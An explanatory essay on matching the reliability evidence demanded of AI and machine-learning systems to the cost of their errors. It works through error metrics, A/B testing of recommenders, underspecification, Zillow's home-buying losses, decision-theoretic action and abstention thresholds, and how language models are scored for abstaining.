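# Reliability evidence for AI when errors become costly

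## What makes an AI error cheap or costly

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from past examples to make predictions about new cases. Streaming services use it to suggest films, banks to screen loan applications, hospitals to flag patients who may be getting worse, and carmakers to steer cars. Companies also use it in AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or changing database records. All of these systems make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters varies greatly between uses. So does the amount of reliability evidence that people can reasonably ask for before they rely on a system. Reliability evidence means the measurements, trials and operating records that bear on whether a system is dependable enough for a given use. The amount a use requires depends largely on the error cost,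 which is the harm or loss that follows from one wrong output, whoever bears it.

Suppose a streaming service's program gives a 95% chance that a viewer will enjoy a film and puts it at the top of the screen, but the viewer turns it off after ten minutes. A hospital's program gives a 95% chance that a patient is free of infection and raises no alarm, but the patient has an infection that needs treatment within hours. Squared error, a standard measure of the gap between prediction and outcome, is 0.9025 in both cases, although the first error wastes ten minutes and the second may be fatal.

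Besides the more obvious difference in the size of the loss, film recommendations and infection alarms differ in how the harms from their two kinds of error compare. Recommending a bad film and failing to recommend a good one do about the same harm, since a viewer who never hears of a good film will watch something else. A needless infection alarm leads to a blood test, some extra work for a nurse and perhaps a course of antibiotics, while a missed infection can kill. Combining both kinds of error into one total is therefore much more misleading when judging a hospital alarm than when judging a film service.

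The viewer can also undo the mistake with one button. Nobody can give the patient back the lost hours, though a nurse on her rounds may notice the fever in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a paper from 2026, has a formula that makes room for the nurse. It splits the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

$$P(F) \cdot P(H \mid F, A) \cdot \mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$$

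The expected harm from an AI system depends on the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of that harm. If a hospital cuts nurses' rounds because it now has an AI alarm, a failure is more likely to lead to harm, even though the alarm is as accurate as before.

Feedback is also faster for films. The service learns of its mistake within minutes and can correct for it the same day. The hospital may learn of the infection days later, and may never connect it with an alarm that did not sound. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found AI most valuable in real-time recovery, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. The same study found that trust based on watching outcomes works poorly when failures go unnoticed or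 when a single bad output is catastrophic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats slow feedback as a cost in its own right because it makes it more expensive for people to check a machine's work.

How costly an AI's errors are also depends on how many decisions the losses can average out over. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University who has built automated trading programs, told the Wall Street Journal's Gerry Baker that his high-frequency programs won only 51 or 52% of the time, which was enough because they made so many trades a day. If each trade independently wins or loses one dollar, a program with a 52% win rate has a 52% chance of being ahead after one trade, about 89% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. This works only if each loss is small and all the gains and losses fall on one account. A hospital also has many patients, but a correct alarm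 for one patient does not make up for a missed infection in another.

Different AI errors affect different people. A missed infection harms the patient, false alarms fall mostly on the nurses, and the company that sold the software may be affected by neither. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the example of a loan. The applicant wants approval whatever the chance of repayment, the lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate by race or gender. The usual way of scoring a prediction reflects only the lender's interest.

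### Counting the errors

The basic measures of error all come from one small table. In this invented example, a hospital runs an infection alarm on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the infection.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 160 true positives | 980 false positives | 1,140 |
| **No alarm** | 40 false negatives | 8,820 true negatives | 8,860 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

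A false positive is an alarm or action when none was needed, and a false negative is a missed case that needed one. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of cases in which the condition is present. If 200 of 10,000 cases have the condition, the base rate is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, in this example 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 160 of 1,140, or about 14%, which means about six in seven alarms are false.

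The positive predictive value is low because the base rate of infection is low. With 49 healthy patients for every infected one, even a modest false alarm rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If the same system were used on a ward where 20% of patients have the infection, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would rise to 67%.

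Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is misleading here. The alarm is right for 8,980 patients, or 89.8%, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 9,800, or 98%. The useless program scores higher because accuracy counts a missed infection and a needless blood test as one error each. The alarm catches 160 infections but raises 980 false alarms, so it is the better choice once a missed infection is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm (980 divided by 160). Decision theory converts such a ratio into a threshold probability, the lowest probability at which acting is better than not acting.

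Most systems produce a score, and someone then chooses the score at which the alarm goes off. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores rank cases, regardless of that choice. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of infection will turn out to have one. A system can do well on AUC and badly on calibration. If every score is halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient whose real chance is 40% is now given a 20% chance. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found that ranking and calibration diverged in legal cases. Its elaborate pipeline ranked cases no better than a strong language model alone, with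 an AUC of about 0.83 for both. But after recalibration and added risk controls, the pipeline could separate the cases a machine might decide alone from those that needed a lawyer.

Two further terms, reliability and tail risk, describe what an average can hide. Reliability is how dependably a system performs as required across runs, conditions and time. Two systems may both be right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of cases while the other fails on any given case one time in ten. A user can learn to work around the first system's failures. Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare and very large losses. If 999,999 errors cost a dollar each and one costs ten million dollars, the average error costs about eleven dollars, and ten of those come from the single disaster. Someone who examined a thousand of these errors at random would almost certainly miss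 the disaster and put the average at one dollar.

### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) offers a principle from engineering for organising these differences between uses. It defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes severe enough to count as harms.

Varshney and Alemzadeh define an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, and treat anything below that as a matter of service quality. They don't give a figure for the threshold. In practice, they write, society and the field in question determine what is acceptable, which is why people tolerate far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aviation.

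Above the threshold, Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected cost when the outcome is unknown but its probability distribution is known, as with a roulette wheel. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle fill, and it leaves the distribution unknown or only partly known. They keep this distinction although some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. It is useful for testing because a probability for a situation absent from the data has to come from another source.

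The standard method of machine learning deals with risk alone. Its name is empirical risk minimisation, and it consists of choosing the prediction rule *f* with the smallest average loss on *n* past examples:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{L(f(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + L(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here *x* is the program's input, *y* is the right answer and *L* is a penalty for the gap between prediction and answer. With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected loss on new cases, provided they come from the same distribution as the examples.

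The data used to train a model often differ from the cases it is later used on. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some of the strongest predictors were contract terms that bound staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the old data but would not have held in future. The team caught it only because they had insisted on a model whose rules people could read. The data may also contain too few similar cases. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion. If nobody else in the records resembles such a person, the prediction depends on assumptions built into the model. The team had someone review such cases by hand.

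Even a rule with the lowest possible expected loss can do badly when it is used only a few times. If a program has a true error rate of 1%, its observed rate over a million clicks will almost certainly fall between 0.95% and 1.05%. Over 20 patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, and a single error makes the observed rate 5%. Varshney writes that when a model is used on only a handful of patients, the worst error matters more than the average one.

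More data would narrow these gaps but not close them. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) recalls an old puzzle about listing everything that must be true for a car to start. Fuel and a charged battery are easy to think of, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. Nobody can complete such a list, and a model covering everything would need an impossibly large set of training examples. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model of the world.

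Varshney and Alemzadeh sort applications into three groups. Data products automate information services, such as placing advertisements, recommending media and filtering spam. Decision sciences help people make important decisions about other people, as in parole, medical treatment and lending. Cyber-physical systems combine software with machinery, as in surgical robots, self-driving cars and power grids. In an IBM report version of the paper, they reduce the three groups to two. Type A applications, which include most of the second and third groups, have many sources of epistemic uncertainty and harmful consequences that arrive soon. Type B applications, mostly data products, have milder consequences, and their developers can train on billions of examples and test on millions of clicks.

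Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that serious consequences and high uncertainty usually go together, although the definition doesn't require it. This is the most important claim in the paper. Developers can make millions of minor errors and learn from each, but when errors are grave, there are fewer cases to learn from and experiments are harder to justify, so evidence tends to be scarcest where people need it most.

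Their treatment of data products is easier to dispute. They consider someone who sees advertisements for worse-paid jobs and ends up poorer years later, but decline to call this a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. But a threshold applied to one outcome at a time will miss losses that are small for each person and large across millions of users. Slow harms are also the least likely to show up in click counts. A single bad film suggestion does little harm, but that doesn't establish whether the recommendation system as a whole is harmless.

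### Dhar's map of predictability and cost

Dhar, the trader and data scientist, presented his Decision Automation Map in the Harvard Business Review in 2016. The NYU Center for Data Science, where he is a professor, describes it as a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, from "random" to "sure thing", and represents how often errors occur. The vertical axis is the cost per error, or how bad each error is. Long-term trading sits at the random end, and driverless cars sit near the other end because physics and good sensors make driving fairly predictable.

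An upward-sloping line called the automation frontier divides the chart. The more an error costs, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should handle it alone. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) place spam filtering and bidding for display ads on the automated side because both tolerate mistakes. They put self-driving cars among the uses where even a small remaining error rate is a serious obstacle.

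Better technology, more data, new regulation and changes in society can all move a problem on the chart, and Dhar's own example, driverless cars, has moved. In his 2025 book *Thinking with Machines*, which includes the chart as a "trust heatmap", he suggests that 2025 may come to look like a turning point for driverless cars, according to the newsletter Acronym's *BTS*.

The map works well for sorting problems, and it explains why Dhar would trust an algorithm with his money before his health. It is much less useful for deciding about a particular system. The vertical axis gives each problem a single cost of error, so a missed infection and a false alarm get the same position, as do an ordinary error and a rare disaster. The horizontal axis combines how predictable a problem is in principle with how well a given program predicts it. Dhar told Baker that driverless cars reach 99.999999% accuracy,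 which is one error in 100 million, but what that means depends on the unit. One error in 100 million miles would be a superb record. If the unit is the recognition of a single object, and the car recognises a thousand objects a second, it would make an error about every 28 hours of driving.

Above all, the map doesn't specify what evidence would show that a system has crossed the frontier. More formal versions have the same gap. *Quantifying Automation Risk* derives the level of automation that minimises total cost, then notes that someone must still estimate the chance of harm and the cost functions for each deployment. If one infection alarm made a single error in a test on 100 patients and another made 1,000 errors in a test on 100,000, both would have an observed error rate of 1% and the same position on Dhar's map. But the first result is compatible with a true error rate of 5%, while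 the second nearly rules out any rate above 1.1%.

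## How recommendation systems are validated

Companies that recommend films, songs, hotels and goods use a standard routine to decide whether a new version of a system is good enough. Engineers score it on past data, try it on a random share of live users, release it to everyone gradually and withdraw it if something gets worse. The routine is cheap and catches most mistakes, but it depends on conditions that hold for film suggestions and not for many uses with higher stakes.

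### Scores on past data

Engineers begin by splitting the service's records in two. They train the model on one part and test it on the other, the held-out data, so that it can't score well by memorising the answers. If the model predicts star ratings, they usually measure squared error. If it fills a screen with suggestions, a more useful measure is precision among the top *k* items, which is the share of the *k* highest-ranked items that the user chose. If a viewer watched three of the ten films that a model ranked highest, its precision at ten is 30%. That figure may understate the model's precision, since the viewer might have enjoyed another of the ten that the old system never showed them.

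Netflix made testing on held-out ratings famous. In 2006 it published about 100 million past ratings and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict the held-out ones with an error 10% lower than its own program's. The winning team of 2009 cut the error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, from about 0.95 stars to 0.86. But Netflix never put the full winning system into service. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of running it. By then the company had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched and relied less on their ratings.

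Held-out tests still dominate academic research on recommendation, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026). Researchers generally regard live tests as more realistic, but few academics have a live platform to experiment on.

### Live tests, release and rollback

In an A/B test, the service randomly assigns some users to the new version and leaves the others on the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance at the start. If users of the new version then buy more, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, the new version caused it.

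*COTTI* (2026) describes a short test of a recommender designed to cope with sales promotions. From 1 to 10 December 2025, the developers used a quarter of live traffic to compare it with the system it was meant to replace. The conversion rate, which measures how often interest leads to a purchase, was 3.14% higher with the new system. On 12 December the new system took over all traffic, which left no group on the old one for later comparison. The paper doesn't report how many users were in each group or whether other policies changed during the test, so an outsider can't check how fair the comparison was.

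*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how AI agents at the Chinese games company NetEase read research papers, propose changes to the company's recommender, write the code, train the model and score it on past data. Engineers then choose which candidates go into an A/B test, and human reviewers decide whether a successful one gets full traffic.

Besides the measure they hope to improve, teams usually watch guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse, such as how often the app crashes. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that blocks a change if a guardrail metric gets much worse and sends the change to a human reviewer if the metric gets moderately worse. The reviewer may still approve the change if the gain is large enough. This trade-off is reasonable when the same party gains and loses, as is mostly the case when a company gives up some clicks for more sales,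 but it is harder to defend when the company gains and a user loses.

Checks continue after release. *SAGE* (2026), which includes a test on job-search alerts, describes measuring the relevance of results daily, because quality can fall before usage does.

Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments, according to Rydberg (2026) in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*. Rydberg attributes this to guardrails, but the post also seems to count changes that failed to improve their target or gained too little to be worth the complexity. The post appeared on the blog of a testing product that Spotify sells, so the number is best treated as approximate. Spotify's earlier and more detailed *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, roughly 12% of experiments find a clear improvement and about 64% yield enough information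 for a decision of some kind.

### How well past data predict live results

Companies could skip many of these tests if scores on past data predicted live results well. The travel site Booking.com examined this in a 2019 paper on about 150 machine-learning models it had used with customers. *150 successful machine learning models* (acolyer, 2019) summarises the paper and reports that a better model did not necessarily bring more business.

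The Booking.com paper suggests several reasons why a model that predicts better may not be more valuable. Further improving a particular prediction may add no value. The old and new models may make the same predictions for most customers, so few people see a difference. A model may get better at predicting clicks without producing more bookings. Customers may find a very accurate prediction unsettling. A score on past data also doesn't measure speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions, so a more accurate but slower model can lose money. The company therefore measured the value of its models in randomised trials. When comparing two models, it looked at the customers for whom their predictions differed, since the rest would see the same thing either way.

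Offline scores can still be useful. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large live experiment at the German online shop OTTO, giving different groups of users recommendations tuned to different offline measures. Some of those measures tracked clicks, purchases and units sold. But identifying them required a live experiment, and the same measures may not be predictive at another shop.

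The NetEase system shows what can happen when a program relies on offline scores for too long. If a change raised the offline score by more than a fixed amount in a single run, the system adopted it as the baseline for later experiments. A lucky result could become permanent, and a series of them would look like steady progress. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet". The reference threshold in their analysis was no larger than the ordinary spread of results: it was 0.001, while the middle half of all measured changes spanned about 0.0012. Some of that spread came from real differences between candidates, and the number of adopted changes that were flukes can't be determined from the records. But if none of the 1,586 candidates had any real effect and noise alone pushed 5% of them above the threshold, the system would still have adopted about 79.

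A/B tests limited the damage at NetEase. All nine recorded launches showed gains, mostly of 1 or 2%, over a control group running at the same time. Developers who can't run live tests don't have this check.

### What the routine takes for granted

Live tests are experiments on customers, and at Spotify's rollback rate, up to four in ten give some customers a worse version. That is acceptable when the worst result is a dull playlist. A hospital that tested infection alarms this way would learn that a version was worse from the infections that version missed. When a single loss can be very large, people need good evidence before the live test begins, and the held-out score may be most of what they have by then.

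The test also depends on fast feedback, which film services have. Booking.com had a harder time, because a prediction about whether a guest will leave a review can't be checked until the trip is over. Its engineers looked at the distribution of the model's outputs, since a model that separates two groups well tends to produce two distinct peaks. This catches some defects early, but a model can produce two clear peaks and still have the groups the wrong way round. Slow feedback also leads teams to use quicker measures such as clicks. Rydberg describes changes that users like because they are new but stop using within weeks. A ten-day test would record these as successes.

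Large numbers of users make it possible to detect small effects. Suppose a service splits a million users evenly between two versions. On the old version they average 10 clicks each over the test, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages, is

$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{500{,}000}} = 0.02 \text{ clicks}$$

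If the new version raises the average to 10.1, the gap is five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests. The company can be confident of a 1% improvement.

Now suppose the new version also seriously harms one user in a million. Among its 500,000 users, the expected number of victims is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. A single case would be weak evidence, because a case unrelated to the change would fall in the new version's group half the time anyway. Even if the victim stopped using the service and made no clicks, the group's average clicks would fall by only 0.00002, a thousandth of the standard error, which is too small to detect. The company would see a clear success and release the new version, and at 100 million users about 100 people would be seriously harmed. Ruling out a failure this rare takes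 a far larger test.

Many serious uses of AI have too few cases even for an ordinary comparison. A hospital comparing two versions of an infection alarm would need about 900 infected patients on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 85%. If 2% of patients are infected, that means about 90,000 patients in all. Even Spotify, which had 696 million users in 2025, reports that it constantly struggles to test its ideas precisely enough.

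Finally, the company has to be able to undo a change to the software. For a playlist recommender, restoring the old version undoes nearly all the harm. But if a program has already denied a loan, discharged a patient or bought a house, restoring the old version doesn't reverse that action.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers who can't safely run a live test often rely more on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found a problem with this approach that more data of the same kind would not necessarily solve.

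Researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting values. On pictures held out of training, all 50 models scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the held-out pictures was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones.

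D'Amour and colleagues named the cause underspecification. The training data and the score don't contain enough information to single out one model, so the procedure returns an arbitrary one of many models that score about equally well. In IBM's resignation project, any model trained to fit the old data would have tended to make the same mistake, whereas with underspecification, one developer may get a sound model and another a fragile one from the same data and code, and they can't tell which is which from the held-out score.

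The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. For a skin-disease model, accuracy on one skin type varied between versions more than chance would suggest, but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

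In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image models and found that those with higher held-out accuracy usually did better on new kinds of data too, with exceptions that included a set of tissue images from different hospitals. This is compatible with D'Amour's finding because Miller's models ranged from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour's had nearly equal held-out scores. A held-out score can therefore help a developer discard bad models, but it is much less useful for choosing among the good ones.

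D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing the required behaviour directly. A developer can compare accuracy across groups of patients, try images from new equipment, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These tests are well worth running, but they can miss failures under conditions that nobody thought to test.

### Zillow's house purchases

Since 2006, the American property website Zillow had published the Zestimate, a computer's estimate of what a home is worth. It later entered a business where similar predictions committed its own money. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 puts the median error of the Zestimate at 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for homes that were not. On a home worth $387,600, the average price of those the company sold in 2021, an error of 7.26% is about $28,000, but an owner who looks up the estimate out of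 curiosity loses nothing by it.

In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and sold them on. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even (Zillow Group, 2021). The company had tested the idea on historical data and in many simulations. The Zestimate's error figures give a sense of how narrow the two-point margin was, although they don't measure forecasts of future prices.

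Zillow's forecasts were wrong in both directions. Its margin per home was 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021, and it expected a loss of 5 to 7% in the fourth. The second-quarter profit was also a forecasting failure, because it exceeded Zillow's own target. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that Barton told investors the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible".

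When Zillow buys homes, overestimates also matter more than underestimates, because owners are more likely to accept high offers. Suppose Zillow makes offers on homes worth $400,000, and half its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, Zillow buys one home in ten, and three quarters of its purchases are at the high price. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per home. A held-out test on all homes would not detect this, because the average error across all offers is zero.

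Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, so this kind of selection could have been substantial. But that figure doesn't show how much selection cost Zillow, and Barton blamed volatile forecasts. Selection would also have affected the profitable second quarter, so it can't explain the swing by itself.

Buying many homes did not protect Zillow either, because errors could not average out across its purchases as they could across Dhar's high-frequency trades. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. If the forecasts for those 9,680 homes had independent errors of 10% each, the average error would have been about 0.1%. But if a forecast for the whole market is 5% too high, that error applies to every home, and buying more homes increases the loss.

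On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, and on 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, and expected to lose another $240 to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). Many of these were already under contract, so the company had to keep buying homes at prices it knew were too high. The losses were smaller than expected, with a write-down of $407.9 million for the whole of 2021. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax that year.

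The write-downs are the part that pricing explains most directly, since Zillow recorded them because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reported that a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes found vast overpayment in some cities.

The forecasts went wrong partly because the housing market froze during the pandemic and then prices rose at a record pace. The economist Ali Wolf commented that "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Barton did not blame only bad luck, however, and told investors that it would be naive to assume that no such shock would come again. A company that holds thousands of homes for months has to expect a market shock sooner or later, and Zillow's tests on past data had not prepared it for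 this one.

Third-quarter revenue from homes was about $250 million below the middle of the company's forecast, mainly because shortages of workers and materials kept it from renovating and reselling homes fast enough. Most of that shortfall was delayed revenue rather than losses on the price of homes. But the delays also made the pricing problem worse, because each extra month gave prices more time to move away from what the company had predicted. The company's accounts don't divide the total loss among these causes, and because the causes interacted, there may be no clean way to do so.

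### When recommendations do lasting harm

Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that some recommendation errors do serious harm. In schools, software that chooses exercises also determines what a pupil doesn't see. A run of slightly wrong choices can hold the pupil back in ways that are hard to notice or reverse, and teachers often see only a summary afterwards. On social media, recommendations can spread conspiracy theories and hateful posts, and the systems meant to catch such material work unevenly. A review of Meta's platforms in Israel and Palestine found that the company had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, which probably explains why it flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate.

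This short position paper argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how common such harms are. Within those limits its argument is sound, and it implies that the type of software is a poor guide to how much harm its errors do. A program that suggests the next film and one that suggests the next mathematics exercise may share most of their code, even though their errors can differ in harm.

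For such uses, an A/B test can still provide good evidence if its designers change what it measures and how long it runs. A test of school software could assign whole classes at random and compare their end-of-year exam marks, with separate results for weaker pupils. A social network could keep a small random group on the old system for many months, which would reveal slow effects that a ten-day test misses. But people in that group would still read posts by users whose behaviour the new system had changed. If the whole network became angrier as a result, comparing the two groups would understate the harm or miss it entirely.

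## How accurate a system must be before it acts

An A/B test shows which of two versions does better on average, but a system in use has to decide about one case at a time. An infection alarm must sound or stay silent for a particular patient, and an AI agent must delete a particular database record or leave it. Usually the system has only a probability that acting is correct. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, derives the threshold probability for acting by comparing the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of wrongly failing to act.

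### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the alarm's program gives a patient a probability *p* of infection. If the alarm sounds, it is a false positive with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, $C_{FP}$. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false negative, $C_{FN}$. Sounding the alarm is at least as good as silence when

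$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. If a missed infection is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the hospital should sound the alarm for many patients who are probably healthy. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life to use the formula. But someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed infection.

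The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original derivation, which compares the benefit *B* of treating a patient who has the disease with the harm *H* of treating one who doesn't, and puts the treatment threshold at 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). This is the same formula, with *H* as the loss from a false positive and *B* as the loss from a false negative. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold and treat at once if it is above the upper one. Between the two, the test is worth its risks.

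*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave machine learning a more general rule for when to act, in which correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. In one example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Because the threshold depends on the amount, using a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

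Elkan also found a mistake in a widely used German credit dataset. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which remains a one-in-six chance of default, but it distorts totals. Elkan compares a group of one accepted and one rejected customer of each kind, good and bad, with a group of four customers who all receive loans and repay them. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the faulty table shows a difference of 6.

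### When a machine should act alone

The rule for automation has the same form. If a correct action gains *B* and a wrong one loses *L*, acting has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is now the probability that the action is right. If doing nothing is worth zero, the machine should act only when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

| Loss from a wrong action ÷ gain from a right one | Probability of being right must exceed | Wrong actions per 1,000 that cancel all the gains |
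|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 |
| 99 | 99% | 10 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 |

These thresholds are break-even points, so a system that only just meets its threshold produces no net gain. No single accuracy figure can serve as a standard, because the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The infection alarm should act at 5% because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed infection, while an action that does a lot of damage when it is wrong may need 99.9%.

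Both *B* and *L* depend on what would happen otherwise. Suppose an AI agent deletes duplicate customer records. Each correct deletion saves $2 of an employee's time, and each wrong one costs $2,000, so the agent must be about 99.9% sure before it deletes a record. If the company can restore a record from backup for $18, *L*/*B* falls to 9 and 90% is enough. Making errors reversible can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the model.

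The threshold applies to the probability that the system is right in each case, not to its average accuracy. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time overall might have 99.5% confidence on 60% of cases and about 88% on the rest, with both figures matching its actual accuracy. If an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct action does good, acting on every case loses an average of four units per case, where one unit is the benefit of a correct action. If the same model acts only on the confident 60%, it gains about 0.3 units per case, averaged over all cases.

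### Abstention

A system abstains when it declines to answer or act and hands the case to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for abstaining in pattern recognition. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of *c*. The expected loss from answering is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, so the system should abstain when that probability is at most 1 − *c*, which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule. If handing over a case is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

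Chow's rule counts all errors equally, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose a needless infection alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed infection as 19, and a nurse's examination as 0.5, and the nurse is always right. The program should then sound the alarm when the probability of infection is above 50%, stay silent when it is below about 2.6%, and send the nurse in between. The old 5% threshold falls inside the range where the program sends the nurse. Pauker and Kassirer found the same pattern, with a medical test in place of the nurse.

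### Scoring language models for saying "I don't know"

Most tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that when a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model does best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

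$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. It is the automation rule again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*). Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which doesn't match its own formula.)

A scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain at the right time, but it doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule. Models may also ignore the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from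 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, they hardly took the threshold into account.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a program that never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty grew. A model may have its own threshold when none is stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts it at 38.6% for Gemma 27B. By the automation formula, that threshold would suit a user for whom the harm of a wrong answer is only about 0.6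 times the benefit of a right one.

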